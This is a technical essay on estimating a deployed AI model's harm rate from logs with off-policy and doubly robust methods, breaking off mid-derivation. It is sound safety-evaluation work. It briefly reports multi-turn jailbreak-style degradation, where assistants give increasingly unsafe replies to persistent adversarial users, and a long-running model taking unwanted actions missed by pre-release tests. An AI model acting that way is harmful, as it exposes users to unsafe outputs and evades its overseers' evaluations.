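# Estimating a Deployed AI Policy's Harm Rate from Logs: When Doubly Robust Correction Helps over Long Horizons

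## What the harm rate is and what the logs must contain

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would perform from records of what a different rule did. It draws on the statistics of medical treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes, and on reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to make sequences of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) translates between the two fields' terms. In AI safety, the same methods can estimate a harm rate, which is how often an AI system would cause harm if its maker released it. The simplest estimate uses only a fitted model of harm. A doubly robust estimate adds a correction computed from the logs, and it approaches the true rate as data accumulate if either of two fitted components approaches its own true value. How much the correction helps depends on which harm rate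 the evaluator wants and what the logs contain.

Suppose a company that runs a chat assistant has a month of logs from its current model and wants to know a new model's harm rate before releasing it. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The current model is the logging policy, which much of the literature calls the behavior policy, and the new model is the target policy. The situation, or state, S is the model's full input: the conversation so far, the system prompt and any tool results. The action A is the reply or tool call. The harm indicator H is 1 if the action turns out harmful and 0 if not, so a higher average is worse.

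OpenAI has done a version of this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with deployed GPT-5-series models, cut each off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the forecast was the share of bad replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, and says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

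When a grader can recognise the harm from the reply itself, regenerating replies in this way may be enough. Harm that depends on what happens after the reply is harder to estimate, because the logs contain the user's reaction to the old model's reply, and no user has yet reacted to the new one.

### Three harm rates

*Harm per response* is the chance that a single reply is harmful, when the context comes from the logs and the reply from the target policy π:

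E[H], with S from the logs and A from π

*Harm per conversation* is the chance of at least one harmful reply in a conversation of T turns, with the target policy answering throughout:

P(Hₜ = 1 for some t = 0, 1, …, T−1)

The *discounted long-run rate* covers a run of interactions with no fixed end:

J(π) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[Hₜ], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying the sum by (1−γ) makes it a weighted average between 0 and 1. If every exchange had a chance 1−γ of ending after each turn, the sum without the factor (1−γ) would be the expected number of harmful replies before the exchange ended, and J would be that number divided by the expected length.

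Some evaluators prefer not to discount and instead use the long-run average, which is the limit of (1/T) Σₜ E[Hₜ] as T grows. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an algorithm for estimating this average from logs. The average gives no weight to harm that occurs only early on, so it suits an agent that runs for months better than a chat that lasts ten minutes.

Which of two policies is safer can depend on the target. Suppose every logged context is an ordinary exchange. Policy 1 gives a harmful reply 1% of the time and never changes the character of the exchange. Policy 2 gives a harmful reply 0.5% of the time in ordinary exchanges, but after each of its turns the exchange has a 2% chance of escalating. An escalated exchange stays escalated, and 10% of Policy 2's replies in it are harmful. If γ = 0.95 and escalation is independent of whether the reply just given was harmful, the rates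 are as follows.

| Target | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per response | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| At least one harm in 5 turns | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| At least one harm in 10 turns | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Discounted long-run rate, γ = 0.95 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Undiscounted long-run average | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Policy 2 is half as harmful per reply but three times as harmful over the discounted long run. Both figures are exact, so a better estimator would not remove the difference.

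Real models show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) paired each of three open-weight models with a second copy of itself playing a persistent adversarial user, and had a safety classifier label every reply. Across models and prompts, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. On the medical-advice prompt, GPT-OSS-20B began worse than Llama-3.2-3B, with 10% of first replies unsafe compared with none. By the sixth reply Llama was worse, with 57% unsafe compared with 54% for GPT-OSS, and by the fifty-first the rates were 78% and 72%. The gaps are small, each model faced a different adversary (its own copy), and there were only two prompts, so this is weak evidence about those particular models, but it is decent evidence that a first-reply rate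 can miss most of the harm when a user keeps pushing.

The problem looks less severe in ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues call their method a "single-turn approximation" and, in preliminary experiments, found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. They also split their forecast error for GPT-5.4 into the part caused by using the previous model's conversations as context and the part caused by differences between the simulated environment and the live product. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old contexts were therefore an acceptable substitute when one chat model replaced a fairly similar one, but this gives little reassurance about agents that work unattended for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model whose persistence gave it more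 opportunities for unwanted actions. In limited internal use, it failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

### The Markov decision process, Q and the Bellman equation

To estimate a long-run rate from finite logs, an analyst needs a model of how one situation leads to the next. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines by its states, its actions, a rule for moving between states, a reward and a discount factor. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the current state. The action produces an immediate reward, which here is the harm indicator, and the process moves to a new state S′. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of moving to each new state depend only on the current state and action, not on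 the earlier history. It is also stationary, meaning that these probabilities are the same at every step.

1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99, where the weight on a future harm halves about every 69 steps. Choosing γ is part of choosing what to estimate. In the two-policy example, the discounted ranking flips once the effective horizon passes about 3.8 turns, so an evaluator who picks γ = 0.7 and one who picks γ = 0.8 will recommend different models from the same facts.

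The central object is the value function Q. For a state s and an action a, Q(s, a) is the expected discounted harm from now on if the system takes action a in state s and follows the target policy ever after:

Q(s, a) = E[H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + … | S₀ = s, A₀ = a]

Q ranges from 0 to 1/(1−γ). J is the average of Q over the starting situations and the target policy's first actions, multiplied by (1−γ). The term "value" comes from settings where reward is good, but here a higher value means more expected harm.

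An infinite sum looks impossible to learn from a month of logs. The way round it is to notice that everything after the first term is itself a discounted sum of the same kind, starting one step later. This gives the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[H + γQ(S′, A′) | S = s, A = a], with A′ drawn from the target policy in state S′

In words, the expected harm from this point onward equals the expected harm now plus γ times the expected harm from the next point onward. Only one function satisfies this equation. Chen and colleagues show that applying the right-hand side to any two functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. Since the right-hand side leaves a solution unchanged, there cannot be two different solutions.

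We can apply the equation to Policy 2. Let v be the value of an ordinary exchange and w the value of an escalated one, each averaged over the policy's replies. An escalated exchange stays escalated, so w = 0.10 + 0.95w, which gives w = 2. An ordinary exchange has v = 0.005 + 0.95(0.98v + 0.02 × 2), which gives v ≈ 0.623. Multiplying v by 1−γ = 0.05 gives the 3.1% in the table. Most of that comes from the 2% chance each turn that an ordinary exchange escalates, because an escalated exchange has two expected harms.

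The equation links only a state, an action, an outcome and the next state, so short records can help estimate a long-run target. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) uses the equation this way to project the long-term effects of a product change from a short experiment. This approach assumes that later steps follow the same rules as the recorded ones.

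To fit harm per conversation into the same framework, the analyst expands the state to include the turn number and whether harm has already occurred, counts only the first harm, and sums without discounting up to turn T.

### When logs can reveal the target

Estimating a new model's harm rate from another policy's logs requires several substantive conditions and one that is almost a matter of definition: a recorded action must be the same action when the new model takes it. A log that reduces replies to categories such as "refusal" can violate this condition, because a curt refusal and one that offers a crisis line may lead to very different next messages.

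**Overlap** requires that every action the target policy might take, in every situation it would reach, had some chance of appearing in the logs. Deployed language models can violate this requirement through top-p sampling, an ordinary setting that keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a total probability p, and discards the rest. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training language models, points out that when p is below 1, every discarded token has a logging probability of zero, and its experiments turn the truncation off. If a new model uses such a token, it produces a reply the old model could never have given, and reweighting the logs cannot recover that reply's effects.

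The logs must cover situations as well as actions. Van der Laan and colleagues stress that randomising actions guarantees a variety of actions only in the situations the experiment visited. If sustained use of the new model leads users to other situations, the logs may contain little data on them, even though every action was randomised. The visitation ratio measures this gap by comparing how often the new policy and the logging policy reach a given situation and action.

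**The logs must record every cause that affects both action and harm.** Statisticians call this condition sequential ignorability, and *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) describes it as the standard assumption in the field. For example, some products use a router to send each query to one of several models. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that if harder queries go to the larger model, a naive comparison of outcomes makes that model look worse than it is. The analyst can adjust for difficulty if the log contains whatever the router used to judge it. Otherwise, collecting more records won't remove the bias.

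Rawat quantifies this with a machine-replacement problem. A hidden grade raises an engine's chance of deteriorating from 0.3 to 0.7 and the operator's chance of keeping it from 0.25 to 0.75. Among the engines the operator kept, 60% deteriorate. If the operator had kept every engine, 50% would have deteriorated. Solving the Bellman equation with the 60% figure gives a long-run value of 4.74, while the true value is 5.34. Simulated logs reproduced this error almost exactly, and recording the grade nearly eliminated it.

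If a developer logs a single model's complete input, the only other influence on the reply is the random draw of tokens, which is unrelated to the user's hidden circumstances. Problems can arise when inputs are missing from the log, such as a stored memory about the user or an abuse score that silently triggers a different system prompt. Frauen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for routed systems.

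The infinite-horizon argument requires the recorded state to contain everything that affects what happens next, so that earlier history adds nothing. Rawat keeps this condition separate from ignorability because a log can meet either one without the other. Treating the latest user message as the state of a chat would violate the condition. In the conversations that Salmani and Lewis generated, the adversarial user's messages tended to become safer as the exchange went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the replies depended only on the latest message, they should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis interpret the pattern as dependence on history, in which earlier concessions remain in the context and lead to more. They caution that a message the classifier passes as safe can still serve the harmful aim indirectly.

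Defining the state as the whole conversation makes the Markov property far more plausible, but long conversations almost never repeat, so overlap becomes harder to satisfy. van der Laan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the state contains a fixed number of past values or a short summary of the history. When the recorded state is incomplete but the actions don't depend on anything hidden, estimation is still possible but harder. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) shows that the best achievable error then shrinks at a rate that depends on how quickly the influence of the past fades and how much the two policies overlap.

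**The chance of harm must stay the same over time** for a given state and action, and so must the chance of each next state. Changing the system prompt halfway through the month breaks this assumption if the log omits the prompt. Williams and colleagues found that for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within a single deployment than between one deployment and the next. They could not separate the effects of changes in how people used the product from those of system-prompt updates and other adjustments during the deployment. Pooling logs from such a month gives an average over several versions of the product, which may not include the one about to ship. Users also differ from one another. In *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023) handle variation over time and between users by giving each person and each period its own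 unobserved factor. This replaces the assumption that nothing drifts with an assumption about the form of the drift.

### What to log

Most of these conditions are easier to meet while collecting the logs than afterwards. A usable record of one step has seven fields.

- Context: the complete input to the model, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, stored memory and tool results, along with anything a router used to choose the model.
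- Action: the exact reply or tool call, and not a category that stands for it.
- Action probability: the value the serving software computed at the moment of generation, with the temperature and any top-p or top-k limit. Recomputing it later in other software is risky. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the probabilities that training and inference software assign to the same tokens, and finds the two drifting apart as training sharpens the model.
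- Harm label: the 0 or 1, the grader and its version, and the rule that decided which records got a label at all. Labels can be wrong, which is a separate problem from their being missing.
- Next context: whatever arrived after the action. The record should distinguish a conversation that ended from one where logging stopped.
- Conversation identifier: turns within a conversation depend on one another, so the sample size that matters for uncertainty is the number of conversations. If harm can build up across a user's sessions, the log also needs a pseudonymous user identifier.
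- Model version: the exact model, system-prompt version and time, so that an analyst can split the logs wherever the product changed.

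## Correcting a one-response harm estimate

With such a log in hand, the easiest target is harm per response, because only the reply changes. Let b(a | s) be the probability that the logging policy gives reply a in context s, let π(a | s) be the same probability for the target policy, and let q(s, a) be the chance that the reply is harmful. This q is the value function Q with γ = 0, since nothing after the reply counts. The harm rate is

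ψ = E[ Σₐ π(a | S) q(S, a) ]

where the sum runs over the possible replies.

### Three estimators

The plug-in estimate replaces q with a fitted model q̂, for example a classifier trained on the harm labels in the log:

plug-in = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | Sᵢ) q̂(Sᵢ, a)

A language model has too many possible replies to sum over, so an analyst samples some replies from the target policy and averages their predicted harm. OpenAI's deployment simulation is an estimate of this kind, with the automated grader as q̂. Plug-in estimates vary little from one log to the next, but any average error in q̂ biases the estimate by the same amount.

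Inverse-probability weighting needs no model of harm. It averages the observed labels after giving each record a weight:

weighting = (1/n) Σᵢ w(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) Hᵢ, with w(s, a) = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

If the target policy gives a harmful reply three times as often as the logging policy does, that reply counts three times. If b is right and the overlap condition holds, the estimate is correct on average, though a few heavily weighted records can dominate it.

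The doubly robust estimate combines the two:

doubly robust = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | Sᵢ) q̂(Sᵢ, a) + w(Sᵢ, Aᵢ) (Hᵢ − q̂(Sᵢ, Aᵢ)) ]

The sum over replies is the plug-in estimate again. The rest is the one-step correction, a weighted average of the model's prediction errors on the log. *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022) gives this formula for the average outcome when a new rule assigns treatments at random. If q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to plain weighting.

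Suppose one request in ten is sensitive. The logging policy complies with sensitive requests with probability 0.2, and the target policy with probability 0.6. A compliant answer to a sensitive request causes harm with probability 0.10 under either policy, and nothing else causes harm. The target policy's true harm rate is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.006, three times the logging policy's 0.002.

Suppose the fitted model predicts a 0.05 chance of harm from a compliant answer. The plug-in estimate is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.003, half the true rate. Compliant answers to sensitive requests make up 2% of the log. Each has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the model's predictions for them are 0.05 too low on average. The correction is therefore 0.02 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.003, which brings the estimate to 0.006.

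If the analyst wrongly takes the logging probability to be 0.25, the weight falls to 2.4. The correction shrinks to 0.0024, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.0054. Weighting alone gives 0.02 × 2.4 × 0.10 = 0.0048, which has twice the error of the doubly robust estimate.

| Average estimate (truth 0.0060) | Logging probability 0.20 (right) | Logging probability 0.25 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, model predicts 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
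| Weighting | 0.0060 | 0.0048 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.05 | 0.0060 | 0.0054 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.10 (right) | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |

These figures are averages over many hypothetical logs, and an estimate from a single log would be noisy. In 10,000 records, about 200 would be compliant answers to sensitive requests, and about 20 of those would be harmful. The doubly robust estimate would have a standard error of about 0.0013, nearly the same as weighting, because almost all the noise comes from those 20 harmful replies. The plug-in estimate, with the model held fixed, would have a standard error of only 0.0001, but it would still be biased. With fewer than about 1,900 records, though, the noise in the correction would exceed the bias it removes, and the plug-in estimate would have the lower root-mean-square error.

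### Where the correction comes from

The formula follows from a first-order expansion, much like a Taylor series. Think of the harm rate as a function ψ(P) of the distribution P that generates the records Z = (S, A, H). Fitting models to the log amounts to replacing P with an estimate P̂, and the plug-in estimate is ψ(P̂). Kennedy writes its error as

ψ(P̂) − ψ(P) = −E[φ(Z; P̂)] + R

where the expectation is over true records and R contains only products or squares of the differences between P̂ and P. The function φ is the influence function, which plays the part of the derivative. For the harm rate it is

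φ(Z; P) = Σₐ π(a | S) q(S, a) − ψ(P) + w(S, A) (H − q(S, A))

A record can therefore raise the estimate because its context is riskier than average for the target policy or because its outcome is worse than q predicted for that reply. If the fitted distribution P̂ were the true one, φ(Z; P̂) would average to zero. When P̂ is wrong, the average is generally nonzero, and the leading part of the plug-in error is that average with its sign reversed.

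The log is a sample from the true distribution, so an analyst can average over the log to estimate the true average, which can't be computed directly. Adding the average of φ(Z; P̂) over the log to ψ(P̂) removes the leading error. The two ψ(P̂) terms cancel, leaving the doubly robust formula. The correction is called "one-step" because it resembles a single step of Newton's method, which uses the slope to improve a rough solution.

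What remains is easiest to see by holding the fitted functions q̂ and ŵ fixed and averaging over fresh records. The plug-in part is off by the average of q̂ − q over the target policy's replies. Reweighting turns this into an average over logged replies, E[w(q̂ − q)]. The correction contributes E[ŵ(q − q̂)] on average. Adding them gives

average error = E[ (ŵ − w)(q − q̂) ]

In the example, ŵ − w is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6 and q − q̂ is 0.05 on 2% of records. Multiplying these two errors by the 2% share gives −0.0006, the gap between 0.0054 and 0.006. The estimate is doubly robust because the product is zero if either ŵ or q̂ is right, whatever the other one is. A similar product appears over an infinite horizon, with Q and the visitation ratio in place of q and w.

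The product of two errors is small only when the errors are fairly small. If the analyst assumed a logging probability of 0.08, the weight would be 7.5 and the doubly robust estimate would be 0.0105, which is further from 0.006 than the uncorrected 0.003. In this example, the correction makes the estimate worse once the assumed weight is more than double the true one. A poor harm model can also make the doubly robust estimate worse than weighting alone. With a predicted harm rate of 0.25 and an assumed logging probability of 0.25, the doubly robust estimate is 0.0078, compared with 0.0048 from weighting. Weighting is equivalent to using a model that predicts no harm, which is more accurate than a large overestimate when harm is rare.

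### The product condition

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the leftover bias is at most ‖ŵ − w‖ × ‖q̂ − q‖, where ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size over logged records. Sampling noise shrinks like 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible beside it if this product shrinks faster than 1/√n. This happens when each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01, which equals 1/√n. The two errors can shrink at different rates, so a harm model with error n^(−1/5) is acceptable alongside weights with error n^(−1/3).

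If the condition holds, the fitted functions converge, and cross-fitting deals with overfitting, the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples. The usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is then valid, and the variance is the smallest that a regular estimator can have under the same assumptions (the efficiency bound). Consistency needs only one of the two functions to converge to the truth, but Kennedy points out that if only one does and the models are flexible, the estimate's error will generally shrink more slowly than 1/√n. An evaluator who cites double robustness to defend an interval, rather than just a point estimate, therefore needs the stronger condition.

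Whether a model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) depends on how hard the function is to learn. For a function with s bounded derivatives in d input variables, the best achievable error is of order n^(−1/(2 + d/s)), which shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) only if s is more than half of d. Kennedy gives the example of s = 5 and d = 50, where the rate is n^(−1/12) and halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. Conversation text has far more than 50 dimensions, so a harm classifier can learn at a useful rate only if harm depends on some much simpler pattern in the text, and this cannot be confirmed directly from a log.

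If the server stored the true probability of each exact reply, then ŵ = w and the bias is zero even if the harm model is very inaccurate. Bias can return when an analyst groups replies into categories such as "complied" and "refused", as the example does, because servers don't record the probability of a category. The analyst has to estimate it, either with a classifier or by having the old model answer the same request many times. Grouping also assumes that the two models' compliant answers are equally dangerous.

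Software packages offer this estimate under several names. *Three routes to one answer* (Karim, 2026) shows that augmented inverse-probability weighting, targeted maximum likelihood estimation and double machine learning all use the same influence function for an average treatment effect. Targeted maximum likelihood adjusts the fitted model until the average correction is about zero, instead of adding the correction at the end as a one-step estimate does. This can keep the answer between 0 and 1, while a one-step estimate can fall outside that range. In the example, if compliant answers to sensitive requests made up 2.2% of the log instead of 2% and none caused harm, the doubly robust estimate would be −0.0003.

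Karim compared the methods on data about smoking and weight gain in 1,566 people. Single runs of five implementations gave estimates of 3.32 to 3.49 kg for the average effect of quitting. Three of the implementations shared a model library, and the spread among them could be due to differences in how they split the data and chance variation from using a single split. The methods disagreed more when Karim fitted and evaluated the models on the same records with a binary outcome, and also when he used a dataset with poor overlap. Harm labels are binary, and overlap between two language models is often poor, so the choice of package may matter more for harm rates than it did for weight gain.

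### Cross-fitting

The derivation held q̂ and ŵ fixed while averaging over fresh records, which is not valid if the analyst fits them to the same records that supply the correction. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains that prediction errors on the training data can be too small to provide the intended correction. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised every label makes no errors on the log, so the correction is zero however badly the model predicts harm elsewhere.

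Cross-fitting uses separate data to fit the models and to compute the estimate. The analyst divides the log at random into, say, five parts, fits q̂ and ŵ on four of them, and computes the doubly robust estimate on the fifth. The analyst repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the five results, so every record contributes to the final estimate. All turns from one conversation belong in the same part, because turn 5 shares most of its context with turn 4, and separating them would put much of the same text in both the training and held-out data.

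When the functions are fitted on separate data, using them in place of the true ones adds the product bias and a random error that averages to zero over the held-out records. Kennedy shows that the random error's typical size is at most the error in the fitted influence function divided by √n, so it becomes negligible as long as that function converges to the truth, at any speed. The older approach restricted how complicated the fitted models could be, through a Donsker condition, which can rule out common methods such as random forests.

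The drawbacks of splitting are that each model trains on less data and the estimate depends partly on how the records happened to be divided. In Karim's smoking data, the six doubly robust estimates differed by a median of 0.15 kg on a single split and by 0.07 kg after repeated splitting. *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW* (2026) lists the number of splits, and whether the analyst holds out both fitted functions or only one, among the choices that make similar estimators return different numbers. Tuning a model's settings usually requires further splits inside each training set. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) suggests that the trade-off may differ for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, because it needs no tuning to each dataset.

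### What splitting costs in high dimensions

Losing a fifth of the training data matters little when records far outnumber input variables, but it can matter a lot when the two numbers are comparable. They would be comparable for a harm classifier that takes a 4,096-number summary of each conversation as input and trains on 8,000 labelled records. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, November 2026) studies this case by letting the number of records and the number of input variables grow together. In that setting, a model trained on part of the log can stay worse than one trained on all of it, however large the log becomes.

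Skipping the split isn't safe there. Jain and colleagues give an example in which every outcome equals the same constant c and the target policy is the logging policy, so the correct estimate is c. They fit one small network per action and take a single step of gradient descent. Training on a record moves the prediction for that record towards its outcome, and this effect does not fade as the log grows. The doubly robust estimate ends up off by −ηc(K − 1)/φ, where η is the learning rate, K the number of actions and φ the number of records per dimension. With a learning rate of 0.1, two actions, two records per dimension and c = 1, the estimate settles at 0.95.

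The remedy is to train on the whole log and then use the sequence of training steps to calculate how much each record influenced its own prediction. Removing that influence (the Onsager correction) gives an adjusted prediction that behaves much like one from a model that never saw the record. The analyst uses these adjusted predictions to decide when to stop training and to compute the doubly robust estimate. In simulations with 2,048 dimensions and 4,096 records, the adjustment cut the bias of the same-sample estimate from 0.0149 to 0.0006.

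The adjusted estimate's advantage over cross-fitting was mostly that it took less computing time. In the same simulations, its root-mean-square error was 0.0183, compared with 0.0185 for ten-part cross-fitting with the new rule for when to stop training. With 1,024 dimensions and 32,768 records, mean squared error was within about 1% of what the true outcome function would have given, with or without splitting the data. Within cross-fitting, the stopping rule also lowered the fitted models' prediction error by 19% to 42% compared with choosing the stopping point on a further split.

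The theory assumes normally distributed contexts, average outcomes that depend on a single linear combination of the inputs, and known logging probabilities that are the same in every context. The last assumption can hold in a randomised experiment, but not for a chat model whose replies depend on the request. The method also has no proven confidence interval yet. For ordinary chat logs, cross-fitting remains the safer default, and the simulations suggest its disadvantage is small once there are thirty records per dimension.

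### When another procedure can do better

Several recent papers study how accurate any estimator can be when the fitted models are black boxes. In the structure-agnostic framework, the analyst has the fitted functions, bounds on their errors and a fresh sample of n records, but knows nothing about the shape of the true functions. For two possible actions, Jin and Syrgkanis (2024) proved in *Structure-Agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* that no estimator can guarantee a squared error for the average effect smaller than a constant times e × f + 1/n, where e bounds the mean squared error of the outcome model and f bounds that of the estimated action probabilities. The doubly robust estimate achieves this rate, so another estimator can improve on its worst-case error only by a constant factor.

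The proof constructs two collections of possible worlds, all of which agree with the fitted functions to within the stated errors. The records from the two collections are too similar to tell apart reliably, yet their average effects differ by roughly √(e × f). The result also covers weighted effects. If the actions are "comply" and "refuse" and the weight is the target policy's probability of complying, the weighted effect is the target policy's extra harm compared with always refusing.

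Jin and Syrgkanis assume ignorability and overlap. Their lower bound, which shows that no estimator does better than the doubly robust one, also requires the fitted outcome probabilities to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Very rare harms and refusals that never cause harm violate this requirement, so the lower bound does not cover them, though the doubly robust guarantee still does.

Other procedures can win when the analyst knows more. The results from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the partially linear model, in which an action T changes the outcome by the same amount θ in every context:

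Y = θT + f(X) + noise, T = g(X) + η

*It's Hard to Be Normal* (Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that whether double machine learning can be improved on depends on η, the part of the action T that the context doesn't explain. Double machine learning has the best possible rate when T is binary, and essentially the best when η is Gaussian. If η is independent of the context and not Gaussian, another estimator can use the shape of its distribution to reduce the bias further. For example, if both fitted functions have an error of 0.1, the usual bias is of order 0.1² = 0.01. The other estimator can reduce it to order 0.1³ = 0.001 if the fourth cumulant of η, a measure of how heavy its tails are, is not zero. This could help when the action is continuous, such as a dose or a price, but not when it is a binary choice between complying and refusing.

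*Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's approximation error, which would remain with unlimited data, from its stochastic error, which comes from having a finite sample. It considers the case where no available model can learn g, so the usual product of errors does little to limit bias. Its estimator weights each record, without trying to learn g, so that the weighted differences between any two candidate outcome models nearly cancel. Apart from sampling noise and constants, the error falls from the sum of the approximation and stochastic errors to the approximation error plus the square of the stochastic error. If these are 0.0025 and 0.05, the total drops from 0.0525 to 0.005.

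This doesn't contradict the earlier optimality result, because the new estimator uses the whole class of candidate models, not just one fitted function with an error bound. The best tuning for this estimator also makes the outcome model more flexible than the best tuning for prediction, because approximation error counts in full while stochastic error counts only as a square. Gu and colleagues assume that the variables are bounded and that the context does not fully determine the action. They also extend the method to average treatment effects.

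If one learner can fit both functions, *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) offers a further debiasing step that works from any initial fits. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, settled the case of two different learners. Write a for approximation error and s for stochastic error, with subscripts for the outcome (Y) and the action (T). The standard bias bound is (a_Y + s_Y)(a_T + s_T), while the best achievable bias is of order

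a_Y a_T + min{ a_T s_Y + s_T², a_Y s_T + s_Y² }

With both approximation errors at 0.01, s_Y = 0.2 and s_T = 0.02, the standard bound is 0.0063 and the best achievable is 0.0025, ignoring constants. Hu and Simchi-Levi assume bounded variables, uniformly distributed contexts and an action with some variation the context can't explain. They leave the same question open for policy values, which include harm rates.

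Even where the doubly robust estimator has the best possible worst-case rate, it may be inadmissible, meaning that some other estimator never does worse and sometimes does better. *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models* (2026) therefore challenges the use of worst-case optimality to justify double machine learning.

When the log already contains the exact reply probabilities, f and the product are both zero, so these refinements remove little bias from the harm rate estimate. The remaining error is sampling noise, whose size depends mainly on how large the weights become.

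## Reweighting whole conversations and its cost

The weight on a single reply is often modest, but the weight on a conversation is a product with one factor per turn. The probability of a logged conversation is the probability of its opening request, times the policy's probability of each reply, times the probability of whatever the user or the environment did after each reply. Only the reply probabilities differ between the two policies, so the rest cancels when one divides the target policy's probability by the logging policy's. With w as the one-reply weight from before, the weight up to turn t is

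Wₜ = w(S₀, A₀) × w(S₁, A₁) × … × w(Sₜ, Aₜ)

Because of the cancellation, the analyst needs no model of how users behave.

### Trajectory and per-decision weighting

Trajectory weighting multiplies all the harm in a conversation by the weight of the whole conversation. Per-decision weighting multiplies the harm at each turn by the weight up to that turn only:

trajectory = average over conversations of W_{T−1} × Σₜ γᵗ Hₜ

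per-decision = average over conversations of Σₜ γᵗ Wₜ Hₜ

Whole-conversation and per-decision weighting are both correct on average when the logging probabilities are right and overlap holds. Per-decision weighting usually has lower variance because it leaves out the ratios for replies after turn t when weighting a harm at turn t. Those replies cannot change the harm, and their ratios average to 1, so including them only adds noise. Multiplying either estimate by (1−γ) puts it on the scale of the discounted long-run rate. For harm per conversation, the first harm is multiplied by the weight accumulated up to that turn, without discounting.

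### How fast the weights grow

The average weight is 1 at every turn, so the average squared weight, or second moment, measures the noise. If each turn multiplies the second moment by a constant m, whatever came before, it is mᵀ after T turns. In the running example, one request in ten is sensitive, and the target policy complies with 60% of those instead of 20%. If sensitive requests arrive at the same rate throughout, m is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.6²/0.2 + 0.4²/0.8) = 1.10. The table shows this case and two milder ones, each with the change to a 50/50 choice that would produce the same m.

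| m per step | Same as moving a 50/50 choice to | After 20 steps | After 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 55/45 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 21,000 |
| 1.05 | 61/39 | 2.7 | 17,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.10 | 66/34 | 6.7 | 190 million | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |

Dividing the number of conversations by the second moment gives a rough effective sample size. At m = 1.05, 10,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 3,800 after 20 turns and less than one after 200.

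Text makes this worse because the probability of a reply is a product over its tokens. With m = 1.01 per token, the weight of a 1,000-token reply has a second moment of about 21,000, and trials on language models run into this problem. If every token is a two-way choice that moves from 50/50 to 55/45, the median weight of such a reply is about 0.007, and only about one reply in twenty has a weight above 1. Half of the total weight belongs to fewer than one reply in a thousand, and about 40% of 1,000-reply logs would contain none of those replies. The estimate is still right on average across many hypothetical logs, but most individual logs would give one that is too low. Grouping replies into "complied" and "refused" avoids the token problem but keeps the drawbacks of categories.

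### The doubly robust estimate for a conversation

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, carried the one-response correction over to sequences by writing per-decision weighting backwards. At turn t, the estimate of harm from then on is the reply's weight times the harm observed now plus γ times the estimate for the next turn. Each turn is then a one-response problem whose "outcome" is everything that follows, and the expected value of that outcome is Q. Applying the one-response formula at every turn gives

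Dₜ = V̂(Sₜ) + w(Sₜ, Aₜ) × (Hₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(Sₜ, Aₜ)), with D_T = 0

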